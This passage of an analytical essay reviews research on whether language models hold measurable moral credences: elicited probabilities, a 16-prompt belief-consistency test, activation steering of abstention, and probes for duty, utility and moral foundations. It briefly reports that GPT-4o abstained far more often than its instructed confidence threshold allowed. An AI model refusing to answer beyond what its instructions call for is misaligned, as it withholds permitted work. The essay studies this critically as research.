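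The epistemic claim, that the usual techniques may not track models' credences even if models have them, matters most for moral benchmarks. A stated confidence is one sample from the many the model might have produced. Repeating the question gives a distribution, but it depends on the temperature and on whether the software restricts sampling to the most likely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no such restriction, but they argue that even then we lack an account of why answer frequencies should reveal a credence.

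Token probabilities have a different problem, because they are assigned to words rather than to propositions, as credences are. A researcher could add the probabilities of "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" and divide by the total for all affirmative and negative words. But this leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which also express attitudes to the claim. If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, it isn't clear how to combine them into one credence. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

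All of this applies to moral questions. For example, rescaling the probabilities of "1" and "2" in the Moral Machine experiment relies on the kind of link between words and credences that Keeling and Street could not justify. But they say little about inferring credences from a pattern of choices, because the studies they discussed didn't do that.

### The 16-prompt test

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, derived two conditions that a model's choices must meet if its stated probability is its real belief. They assume that the model pursues some goal, perhaps with random errors, but not what the goal is. The first condition is that, once we know the stated probability, the model's decision should give us no further information about whether the claim is true. If a model gives many patients the same 20% chance of a disease, but treats the ones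 who have it more often than the ones who don't, its decisions reflect information that its stated probability leaves out. The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, choices should shift towards actions that are better if the claim is true. In four medical settings, models' decisions revealed information missing from their stated probabilities, though not much for the strongest models.

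Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, went further by not assuming that any single answer expresses the belief. They treat the belief as a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, one for each case, and ask whether it can account for everything the model says and decides about that case. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, their main formula is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1-P(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

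Each prompt has its own constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, which are the same for every case. They determine the value of $z$ at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and how sharply the probability of a yes changes around that point. With $\alpha_j = 4.16$ and $\beta_j = 3$, that probability is 50% when $z$ is 0.2, 8% when $z$ is 0.1, and 83% when $z$ is 0.3. The formula treats the model's stated probability as a noisy measurement of $z$, which puts $z$ on the ordinary probability scale.

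The questions came from three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result. Nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 16 prompts about each of 500 cases per domain. They ran at temperature 1 and reasoned before answering. The prompts were:

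- three requests for a probability, as a number, on a five-point scale and as one of five ranges
- one plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient
- four decisions with a stated threshold, such as "screen if the probability is at least 20%"
- four hypothetical bets
- four decisions that state how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

The last 12 prompts form matched sets. Anyone who maximises expected value should make the same choice when told to screen at a probability of 20%, when offered a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1, and when told that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.

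Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from a model's three probability answers and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions. They also inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions mainly by AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in Kumaran's experiments. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the model said yes gets a higher predicted score than one where it said no, so 0.5 is again chance. For answers with more than two possible values, they used a generalisation of AUC called the concordance index.

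The reported AUCs are above 0.90 for the most capable models. In the main test, highly capable models had concordance scores between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

Two further results make it less likely that the formula was flexible enough to fit anything. First, the researchers predicted answers to one framing, such as the bets, using constants fitted only to the other two, and predicted answers in one domain using constants from the others. For the most capable models, the AUCs stayed close to 1. Second, giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions. It should have improved them if the models' probability reports had reflected one thing and their decisions another, such as a general caution about acting.

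Stated probabilities were good measures of the hidden number. For the best models, the single numerical report recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that the researchers got from all the other answers. This is compatible with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks commitment better than correctness, because a report can fit a model's decisions without being accurate. Weaker models gave less informative reports, and their decisions depended more on framing. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form.

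*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) is less favourable. It found that probabilities elicited in separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as adding up to 1, although stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. This finding and the more favourable one can both be true, because answers can fit one number fairly well on average and still break exact rules.

### What a good fit leaves open

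The models in the 16-prompt test reasoned in writing before they chose, so the degree of belief might exist mainly in that text. A model could write "about 15%, which is above the 10% threshold" and choose accordingly. It would pass the test if it reached a similar estimate each time, whether or not its activations already encoded 15% before it started writing.

Smolin and Wilder found some evidence that reasoning helps form a model's belief about a patient. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so the belief depends partly on which reasoning the model happens to write.

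The same method would be useful for moral questions. If a model's answers to the aunt's dilemma split 60/40 overall but nearly always agreed when the reasoning was held fixed, the split would mostly come from which line of argument the model followed. If the answers still split 60/40 after the same reasoning, we would need a different explanation.

A good fit also doesn't rule out imitation. A system that predicted what one careful doctor would say about each patient could give consistent probabilities and decisions, and so pass the test. On the dispositional view, this is hardly an objection, because having a credence just means behaving consistently like someone who has one. On the representational view, it remains unclear whether the system has a credence. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

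### Does internal confidence cause the decision?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a similar pattern in behaviour, then intervenes on the activations. The researchers gave models 1,000 factual questions with four answer options and calculated confidence from the token probabilities. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Each 10-point increase in its earlier confidence reduced its probability of abstaining by about 12 points. In standardised terms, this effect was roughly ten times as large as the effects of question difficulty, wording and the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia.

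In the steering experiment, the researchers compared Gemma 3 27B's average activations on 25 questions where its best answer was far more probable than abstaining with those on 25 where the gap was small. They then added this difference to the model's activations or subtracted it while the model answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answers, and 26.2% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

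The swing of almost 60 points shows that this direction in the activations controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the direction encodes confidence. The researchers built the direction from the gap between answering and abstaining, so one that simply encoded "don't abstain" might have had the same effect. The 67.1% figure has a similar problem, because Gemma always gave its most probable option and so abstained exactly when abstaining was the most probable. Saying that steering worked by moving probability from abstaining to answering therefore nearly restates the result.

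The results for GPT-4o don't have this problem, because the researchers measured its confidence before offering the option to abstain. In the last phase, they told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. GPT-4o's decisions depended about equally on the threshold and on its earlier confidence, but it was far more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even at a threshold of only 46%.

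The study also complicates the idea of a single degree of belief. Stated confidence and token-based confidence correlated only moderately (about 0.3–0.4), and each helped predict abstention in all four models even when the other was known. Smolin and Wilder, however, found no need for a second number. Even for factual questions, whether one number is enough may depend on the task. Smolin and Wilder's models reasoned first and had no option to abstain, while the models in the abstention study had to answer without extended reasoning.

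### Varying the moral stakes

A similar test for moral credence would vary how much is at stake if an act is wrong. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.3 that it would be wrong for the aunt to tell her niece the truth. If telling is permissible, it achieves a gain of 1. If it is wrong, it brings a loss of $L$. Keeping silent has a value of 0 either way. The expected value of telling is

$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times L$$

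which is negative once $L$ exceeds $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.33$. A model that weighs the stakes in this way should tell below that point and keep silent above it.

Conversely, if the model switches from telling to keeping silent at a loss of $L^*$, its credence that the act is wrong is $1/(1+L^*)$. Telling when the loss is 1 shows only that this credence is no higher than 0.5. If the model still tells at a loss of 2 but keeps silent at 3, the credence must be between 0.25 and 0.33. Testing losses between 2 and 3 would narrow the range.

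A series of choices can also separate models that look alike on a single question. All the imagined models below are free of random error:

| Imagined model | Loss of 1 | Loss of 2 | Loss of 3 | Loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.3, maximises expected value | Tells | Tells | Silent | Silent |
| Credence 0.3, follows the likelier view | Tells | Tells | Tells | Tells |
| Credence 0.3, avoids the worst possible outcome | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
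| Certain that telling is permissible | Tells | Tells | Tells | Tells |
| Imitates a public in which 30% are certain that telling is wrong | Tells 70% of the time | Tells 70% of the time | Tells 70% of the time | Tells 70% of the time |

Varying the stakes reveals the imitating model because its split doesn't change. People who are certain that telling is wrong won't do it even when the loss would be small, and people who are certain that it is permissible expect no loss. Repeating the question at one level of stakes could never show this. The imitating model is harder to distinguish if members of the public are themselves unsure to different degrees, because the share who tell would then fall gradually as the loss grew, much as it would for a single chooser who makes random errors.

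Using Smolin and Wilder's method, researchers could also ask the model for the probability that telling is wrong, or tell it to keep silent if that probability is at least 20%, and check whether one probability fits all the answers. The method's main test can be used on disputed moral questions because, unlike Yamin and colleagues' first condition, it doesn't require knowing which claims are true.

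### Obstacles to a moral stakes test

The formula assumes that the gain and the loss are on one scale, but they come from different moral views. Under a view that permits telling, the gain might be measured by the daughter's welfare, while under a view that forbids it, a broken promise might be a different kind of consideration. *Accounting for Context* (2026), which models a robot's moral uncertainty, avoids this problem in a worked example by assigning numbers to each act under two moral theories and weighting them by credence, but a researcher can't assume that a language model uses the same numbers.

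A switching point depends on both the model's credence and how serious it considers the wrong. A switch at a stated loss of 2.33 fits a credence of 0.3 if the model accepts the stated loss, but it fits a credence of 0.1 equally well if the model treats the wrong as 3.86 times as serious as stated. Explaining the scale in the prompt might help, but the model might then do the arithmetic without drawing on any view about promises.

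Researchers could instead compare moral doubt with factual doubt. In a second version of the story, the promise would clearly be binding if the aunt had made it, but there would be only a 30% chance that she had. If the model switched at the same stated loss in both versions, its moral credence would be about 0.3, whatever scale it used. The comparison would work only if the model considered the two possible wrongs equally serious and responded to moral and factual doubt in the same way.

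A model may also follow a rule that ignores the stakes. *MET* (2026) gives models a menu of ways to handle moral uncertainty, including reasoning within a single moral framework, choosing the most probable answer, maximising expected value and picking the least harmful outcome. In the table, a model that follows the more probable view looks the same as one with no doubt. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes planning systems that can rank moral theories in strict order, so that the higher theory always takes priority. In its example, the utilitarian plan is to steal insulin and the absolutist plan is to wait. If the absolutist theory ranks higher, no amount of utilitarian benefit will change the decision. A model's failure to switch when the stakes rise is therefore not evidence that it has no doubt. Telling the model to maximise expected value would remove some of this ambiguity,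 but the test would no longer show how the model handles moral doubt by default.

Changing the stakes may also change the credence. Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* that whether people accept a bet depends on their degree of belief once it is offered, which may differ from what it was before. The moral version of the bet seems particularly vulnerable to this. A prompt that says breaking the promise would be a terrible wrong, if it is wrong at all, may sound like a hint that it is wrong. The model might then keep silent because its credence had risen, and the researcher would misread the switching point.

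A further difficulty is that moral dilemmas differ both in how likely an act is to be wrong and in how much is at stake. In the kidney test, patients differed in their risk of disease, but the prompts could state the same stakes for all of them. Yamin and colleagues exclude preferences that change freely from case to case, because such preferences could explain any pattern of choices without beliefs. A moral test would therefore need many versions of one kind of dilemma, with the stakes fixed or varied in a known way.

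No published study appears to have inferred a model's moral credence from how its choices change with the stakes. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes close. It describes someone who witnesses an offence, and varies how serious the offence is and how close the witness is to the offender. Models judge whether reporting the offender is right, predict what people would do, and decide what they would do themselves. But a more serious offence makes staying silent more likely to be wrong and, if it is wrong, worse. Either effect could change a model's decision, so the design can't recover a credence.

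## Probes for duty and utility on the ETHICS benchmark

People are often morally unsure because different considerations support different choices. The aunt's promise is a reason to keep silent, and her niece's interest in the truth is a reason to speak. If a language model represents such considerations separately, its answers might vary more when they conflict. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) tested this in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*. They trained one linear probe on questions about duty and another on questions about utility (how good an outcome is for people). Models' answers varied more when the two probes disagreed, but the correlation is modest, and there are good reasons to doubt that the disagreement was a moral conflict.

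### Five tasks and uneven transfer

The questions come from ETHICS, a benchmark that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It has five parts, and Xu and colleagues turned each into prompts that end by asking for (A) or (B):

- **Deontology (duty):** is an excuse, or a supposed responsibility, reasonable? In one item, someone who has been asked to pick up the towels on the bathroom floor replies that there aren't any.
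- **Utilitarianism (utility):** which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it?
- **Virtue:** does a behaviour show a particular character trait?
- **Justice:** is a scenario just?
- **Commonsense:** is an act morally acceptable?

The six models were Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained a separate probe for each task at every layer, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. In Llama, the virtue probe reached 95% accuracy and the utility probe reached 84%.

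They then tried each probe on the other four tasks. Llama's duty probe was right on 67% of virtue items, but its commonsense probe was right on only 51% of justice items, about the rate expected by chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that models do not reduce ethics to a single scale from bad to good, because a probe for such a scale should be about equally accurate on every task.

That doesn't follow, because the labels mean different things in different tasks. In the utility task, the researchers put the more pleasant scenario in position A or B at random, and the label gives its position. A probe for the overall goodness of a prompt would fail on this task even if the model had only one scale. In the virtue task, "yes" means the trait fits the behaviour, and the trait may be bad.

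The duty probe's 67% may not be a success either. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, found that the correct answer was "no" for 88% of the virtue items they sampled from ETHICS. If Xu and colleagues' test items had a similar imbalance, answering "no" every time would score higher than the probe. The failure on justice is more informative because the duty and justice tasks both involve separating acceptable from unacceptable, but a probe could also fail there because the prompts look different.

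### A score for confident opposition

To measure conflict, Xu and colleagues ran the duty and utility probes on the same prompt. Let $p_d$ and $p_u$ be the probabilities that the two probes give to their positive labels. Each probe's confidence is its distance from 0.5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$c = 2\,|p-0.5|$$

The conflict score is

$$C = |p_d-p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u)$$

If the outputs are 0.9 and 0.1, they differ by 0.8 and each probe has a confidence of 0.8, so $C = 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, the difference and both confidences are 0.1, so $C$ is 0.01.

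| Duty probe | Utility probe | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

So the score measures confident opposition. By design, it does not capture cases in which neither probe is confident, although the lack of a clear view about either duty or welfare would make a model a good candidate for moral uncertainty. The last row also shows a quirk in the score, which can be higher for two probes that favour the same answer than for two that mildly disagree.

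A person can be confident that two moral theories give opposite verdicts on an act without being morally uncertain about it. A committed Kantian knows what a utilitarian would recommend and may be quite sure that it is wrong. To calculate a credence about an act from the two theories' verdicts, we also need a credence in each theory. Suppose the aunt ought to tell her niece with probability 0.9 if utilitarianism is correct and 0.1 if the duty view is correct. Someone who divides their credence evenly between the theories has a credence of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ that she ought to tell. Someone with 95% credence in the duty view has a credence of only 0.14, although the conflict score is 0.64 for both people.

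### How well the score predicts unstable answers

Xu and colleagues calculated the score from activations 90% of the way through each network. They chose scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the scores, sampled ten answers to each at a temperature of 1.2, and calculated the entropy of the choices. They report the correlation between conflict and entropy for three models:

| Model | Scenarios | Correlation (95% interval) | Variation in entropy explained |
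|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.362 (0.12 to 0.56) | 13% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.290 (0.16 to 0.41) | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.317 (0.07 to 0.53) | 10% |

The last column is the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in entropy that the score accounts for. That share is around one tenth, and at the lower ends of the Mistral and Llama intervals it is about 1% or less.

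Leaving out the middle half of the scores also makes a correlation look stronger than it would across all scenarios. If the scores followed a bell curve, Mistral's correlation of 0.36 would fall to about 0.27 over the full range. The actual scores don't follow one. Nearly half of Llama's test scenarios scored zero, and 29 of the 62 scenarios in its correlation had both zero conflict and zero entropy.

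The samples are also smaller than they should be. The researchers generated answers to 200 scenarios per model, but for Mistral and Llama only 62 remained after they removed those without valid choices. Yet they report that under 5% of replies were unclassifiable. That is fewer than 100 of the 2,000 replies, which could eliminate at most half of the scenarios. If the removed scenarios were unusually confusing, the correlation could be too high or too low.

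The score was only partly stable when Llama's probes were retrained on resampled data. Scores from different runs correlated fairly well, at about 0.76, but any two runs shared only about 45% of the scenarios in their lowest-scoring quarters. Because the experiment compares high-scoring scenarios with low-scoring ones, many of the scenarios in the low group might not have been there with a slightly different training set.

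### Rewording, steering and difficulty

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran further checks, and they are candid that the results weaken their original interpretation.

In the first test, the probes' outputs on the original scenarios correlated only weakly with their outputs on reworded versions that had the same meaning, so the probes rely partly on the vocabulary and sentence patterns of ETHICS. They therefore lack coherence in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense.

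Some probes on other subjects have still worked on reworded text, while others have failed. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a direction for honesty that had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions in five models, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded questions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for correct answers still had an AUC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions. This was an easier test, because the paraphrases only added openings such as "Simply put" and didn't change the answer itself.

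The steering check was more ambiguous. Pushing activations along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred A or B, but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes had found features of the task format rather than of ethics. They may be right, but if they pushed every item the same way, accuracy had little room to improve. Even a direction that represented "the pleasant scenario is in position A" would push the model towards A on every item, including the half where the pleasant scenario was in B. Asking the model to describe the better scenario, without using letters, would better test what the direction represents.

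The third problem is that the researchers did not control for difficulty. Long or confusing scenarios might make the probes disagree and also make the model's answers vary, without either causing the other. The standard remedy is a partial correlation. If $r_{CH}$ is the correlation between conflict and entropy, and $r_{CD}$ and $r_{HD}$ are their correlations with difficulty, then the correlation that remains is

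$$\frac{r_{CH}-r_{CD}\,r_{HD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CD}^2)(1-r_{HD}^2)}}$$

For Mistral, $r_{CH}$ is 0.362. If difficulty had a correlation of 0.6 with both conflict and entropy, the numerator of the partial correlation would be $0.362 - 0.36$, so the partial correlation would be close to zero. If both correlations were 0.4, the partial correlation would be about 0.24. It is unclear which case is closer to the truth because Xu and colleagues give no figures for difficulty.

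They suggest controlling for the gap between the logits of the two answers, among other things. This would show whether the conflict score is useful in practice, since anyone who can run the probes can read the logits in the same pass. But it would be a poor test of whether conflict causes unstable answers, because if conflict works by bringing the two logits closer together, controlling for the gap removes that effect. A measure from outside the model, such as how often people get an item wrong, would be a safer control.

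### What the two probes disagree about

A conflict between duty and utility requires two verdicts on the same act, which the ETHICS tasks don't supply. The duty labels record whether an excuse or responsibility is reasonable, while the utility labels record which of two scenarios is more pleasant for one person. No label records whether accepting an excuse would be more pleasant than rejecting it, or whether anyone had a duty to bring about the more pleasant scenario.

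The two outputs can therefore differ even when there is no moral conflict. Suppose the duty probe gives 0.9 and the utility probe gives 0.1 because the more pleasant scenario is in position B. The conflict score is then 0.64. If we swap the scenarios, an accurate utility probe will give 0.9. If the duty probe stays at 0.9, the conflict score falls to zero, even though the swap changed nothing morally important.

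For every prompt the researchers scored, at least one of the two probes was applied to a type of question absent from its training data. In their transfer tests, the probes' accuracy dropped on unfamiliar types of question, but their confidence stayed high. The confidence term in the conflict score is meant to filter out cases where a probe is unreliable, and it can't do this if the probe's confidence is high regardless. The choice of layer worsens the problem, because transfer between tasks was best about 65% of the way through the networks and had declined by the 90% point, where the researchers measured conflict.

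A more mundane explanation fits both the correlation and the steering result. Every prompt asks for A or B, so late in the network both probes may partly be detecting the letter that the model is about to give. Two noisy measurements of the same preference for A or B will disagree most often when that preference is weak, which is also when the model's answers vary. This would also explain why the correlation appeared in three different models, since all three were given the same prompts.

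ETHICS is not well suited to studying moral uncertainty, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose examples that were "not ambiguous moral dilemmas" and dropped items on which people disagreed. They also collected a separate set of about 1,000 contentious cases, but the uncertainty in 2020 models' predictions identified these cases poorly, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.69. The contentious set would test the duty and utility probes better than the benchmark's standard examples, provided that both probes had learned to judge the same acts.

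The only finding that holds up is a small correlation between disagreement between two probes on ETHICS prompts and less consistent answers. The reasons for it may have nothing to do with ethics.

### Asking about duty and welfare in the same scenario

Later experiments have avoided some of these problems. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) asked two questions about each scenario. One cited a social rule and asked whether the act was acceptable, and the other asked whether it was acceptable "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". Both questions had the same subject matter, so the type of question couldn't be identified from the subject matter alone. The study also balanced the two types across acceptable and unacceptable acts. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one direction in the activations tracked the type of question and was almost unrelated to the verdict,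 while another tracked the verdict and was almost unrelated to the type of question. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the first direction shifted the model's verdicts considerably.

The probe still did badly with new wording. It correctly identified the type of question for 19 of 32 questions (59%) that Shi wrote by hand. Random guessing would do at least that well almost one time in five, and a simple search for telltale words got 75%. Shi rightly draws only the narrow conclusion that a model that separates the two types has "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory".

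*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026), which shares its first author with the ETHICS study, tests whether steering can make a model apply one ethical theory rather than another. Xu and Sun built one steering direction for Kantian ethics and another for utilitarianism by comparing a model's activations with and without an instruction to apply the theory. A separate model scored the written answers from 0 to 1 on how well they applied each theory. Instructing the three models to use a theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, but the steering directions moved both scores together. At the lower of two steering strengths, the Kantian and utilitarian directions produced word-for-word identical answers in a fifth to more than half of cases.

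The explanation seems to be that the two directions are mostly the same. Only 5–8% of their squared length distinguished one theory from the other, and the shared part resembled a general request to apply some ethical theory. The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so it isn't too crude to separate anything.

These models can clearly reason in a Kantian or utilitarian way, because they do so when told to. This doesn't show that both theories are active and competing when someone asks an ordinary moral question. Showing that would require a direction for each theory that controls the model's use of that theory, and Xu and Sun's directions don't do this.

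### Mixtures of frameworks during reasoning

Huang, Kwak and An instead studied the mixture of moral frameworks that a model draws on as it reasons. They had models write out their reasoning in four steps, identifying the issue, considering intentions and context, looking at the situation from multiple perspectives, and reaching a judgment. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then read each step and divided 100 points among five frameworks: Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics, and two theories that ground morality in agreement, contractualism and contractarianism. Most splits were fairly even, and the leading framework typically got 35 points.

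The researchers trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict these splits from the activations at the end of each step. The table shows the average error, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero would be perfect:

| Model | Equal split | Baseline using the step number | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.199 | 0.159 | 0.123 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.189 | 0.165 | 0.137 |

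The probes' errors were 22% and 17% lower than the baseline's, so the activations carry information about the mixture. But the labels describe text that the model has just written, and the probes' input is the activations at the end of that text. The probes could therefore succeed by detecting traces of words such as "duty" and "harm". To show that they detect anything more, the researchers would need to compare them with a classifier given only the text.

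The labels are also less reliable than they look. Huang and colleagues compared them with the judgments of three trained annotators and found an average cosine similarity of 0.859, where 1 means that two splits have the same proportions. However, any two nearly even splits have a high cosine similarity. For example, the label for GPT-5's first step on the towels item divided the points among the five frameworks as 35, 20, 25, 10 and 10. An annotator who ignored the text and gave every framework 20 points would have scored 0.90 against that label.

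Without steering, both models were slightly more accurate on scenarios where they kept to one leading framework throughout. Steering widened this gap in Qwen from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points but eliminated it in Llama, where it went from 1.3 to −0.2. Only the steered models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, so compression may account for some of the change. In a separate calculation on stored activations, steering reduced switching between frameworks by 6.7% in Llama and 8.9% in Qwen, which Huang and colleagues treat as upper bounds because the models generated no text. Neither analysis measures whether steering makes a model more or less unsure.

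The towels item shows why it would be a mistake to read a split such as 35/20/25/10/10 as credences in five moral theories, even though the points have to add up to 100. By the item's last step, GPT-5 spread its points almost evenly, at 96% of the maximum entropy, yet it judged the excuse acceptable because there were no towels to pick up.

Across all 1,200 scenarios, GPT-5's mixtures averaged 94% of the maximum entropy. A third of the scenarios came from Moral Stories, a dataset that states the relevant moral rule and asks which of two acts is better, and GPT-5 got 98.8% of those right. Since no scenario can exceed 100% of the maximum, the average on these easy scenarios must have been at least 83%. The mixtures also shifted with the instructions. GPT-5's leading framework was on average Kantian in the first two steps, utilitarian when the prompt asked for multiple perspectives, and Kantian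 again in the last step, though these instructions give no reason to change one's credence in utilitarianism.

Points for a framework show only that a text uses the framework's concepts. A text may use them to reject the framework, or because several frameworks agree. Suppose a model writes about the aunt, "She promised her brother, and the truth would only hurt her niece." Half of this is about duty and half about welfare, and both halves favour silence. If the ending were "but the truth would help her niece", the two considerations would conflict, though the mixture would still be half duty and half welfare.

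## Representations of moral conflict in the OLMo models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) claims that base models reading about a dilemma represent "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". This is more than detecting two moral considerations, which a model could do without detecting a conflict between them. A representation of the conflict would be an obvious place to look for moral uncertainty. But the experiments don't separate conflict from moral subject matter or writing style, and a model could represent a conflict without being undecided about it.

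### Six foundations and 15 kinds of dilemma

The study takes its categories from six of the basic concerns that, according to Moral Foundations Theory in psychology, people's moral judgments draw on. These are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The three models belong to the OLMo family from the research institute Ai2. Two have 1.5 billion and 7.3 billion parameters, and the third has 6.9 billion but uses only some of them for each token.

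For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained linear probes to separate morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from matched neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". The study is mostly about how the probes' directions relate to one another.

The usual measure of similarity between two directions is their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the smallest model, the six foundation directions had an average cosine of about 0.26 with one another, while six non-moral directions, for properties such as tense and grammaticality, averaged 0.013. The foundations therefore have something in common, although Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it could be emotional charge rather than morality.

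The six moral foundations form 15 pairs. For each pair, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 dilemmas that set one foundation against the other, 300 in all. In a dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Each dilemma had a matched neutral sentence, and Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each pair of foundations.

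These probes reached a mean accuracy of 94.2%. This figure is inflated because it uses each probe's best result from 16 layers, and each test set had only four pairs of sentences. The dilemmas are clearly easy to distinguish from neutral text, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

### How much of a dilemma its foundations explain

The care direction and the authority direction define a plane, and every direction in that plane is a combination of the two. The direction for dilemmas between care and authority is a vector of length one that may point partly out of the plane. Its projection onto the plane is the part that can be written as a combination of the care and authority directions.

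The **subspace membership** of the dilemma direction is the square of the shadow's length. It is 1 if the pencil lies flat, which would make the dilemma direction a pure combination of care and authority, and 0 if the pencil stands upright. Let $a$ and $b$ be the cosines of the dilemma direction with the two foundation directions, and $c$ the cosine between the foundations. Then

$$S = \frac{a^2+b^2-2abc}{1-c^2}$$

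If the foundations are perpendicular, this is just $a^2+b^2$. The real space has 2,048 dimensions instead of three, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given plane. The table shows averages across all layers of the smallest model:

| Where the dilemma direction might lie | Share of its squared length |
|---|---|
| In the plane of its own two foundations | 9.1% |
| In the plane of two foundations it doesn't involve | 3.9% |
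| In the space spanned by all six foundations | 10.9% |
| In a random plane (expected) | 0.1% |

A share of 9.1% corresponds to a shadow about 0.3 units long, with the pencil rising about 72 degrees from the table. This share is 2.3 times the mismatched baseline. The paper's headline ratio of 2.7 comes from taking each kind of dilemma at its best layer, which gives 11.8% against 4.4%, but Reblitz-Richardson notes that this method biases the figures upward. The other two models show a similar gap. Dilemmas with a foundation in common, such as care against fairness and care against loyalty, also have more similar directions than dilemmas with none in common.

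The dilemma directions therefore carry information about which foundations are involved. The 9% figure would be hard to interpret without the mismatched baseline. At layer 7, the published cosines imply that 12% of the *sanctity* direction lies in the plane of care and authority, even though sanctity is not a mixture of the two. The average dilemma direction has 10% in its own plane at that layer. An overlap of this size can therefore come from whatever all the moral sentences have in common.

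### What the other 90% might be

About 90% of a dilemma direction lies outside all six foundation directions. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this remainder in one passage to features of conflict, such as tension and the framing of a trade-off, and in another says it probably reflects style, since the foundation sentences are plain statements and the dilemmas are more like stories.

The paper's main evidence for the style explanation is that the foundation and dilemma directions formed separate clusters, and that this separation disappeared when the directions were projected onto the foundations' space. This shows that the difference lies outside that space. A representation of conflict could also lie there, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations.

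Some of the remainder is probably estimation error. Reblitz-Richardson calculated each foundation direction by two methods from the same sentences, and the cosine between the two versions was only 0.67 to 0.72. Squaring these gives about 0.5, so by the measure in the table, about half of a foundation direction calculated by one method lies outside the same direction calculated by the other. The dilemma directions were estimated from half as many training pairs as the foundation directions, so they are unlikely to be more precise.

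The probes' accuracy doesn't require a representation of conflict either. Reblitz-Richardson applied the foundation directions, learned from simple sentences without any dilemma, to the dilemma texts. The dilemma scored higher than its neutral partner in more than 95% of pairs, so ordinary moral content was enough to separate dilemmas from neutral texts.

Vocabulary could explain part of this. Reblitz-Richardson's earlier paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), reports that a classifier using only word counts classified 86% of the simple moral and neutral sentences correctly. It therefore introduced a harder set, in which individually mild words change the moral character of an act, as when someone gives the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger or to a wealthy one. The set contains four kinds of contrast, which share almost none of their contrasting words.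 Probes trained on three kinds were right 85% of the time on the fourth, compared with 60% for word counts.

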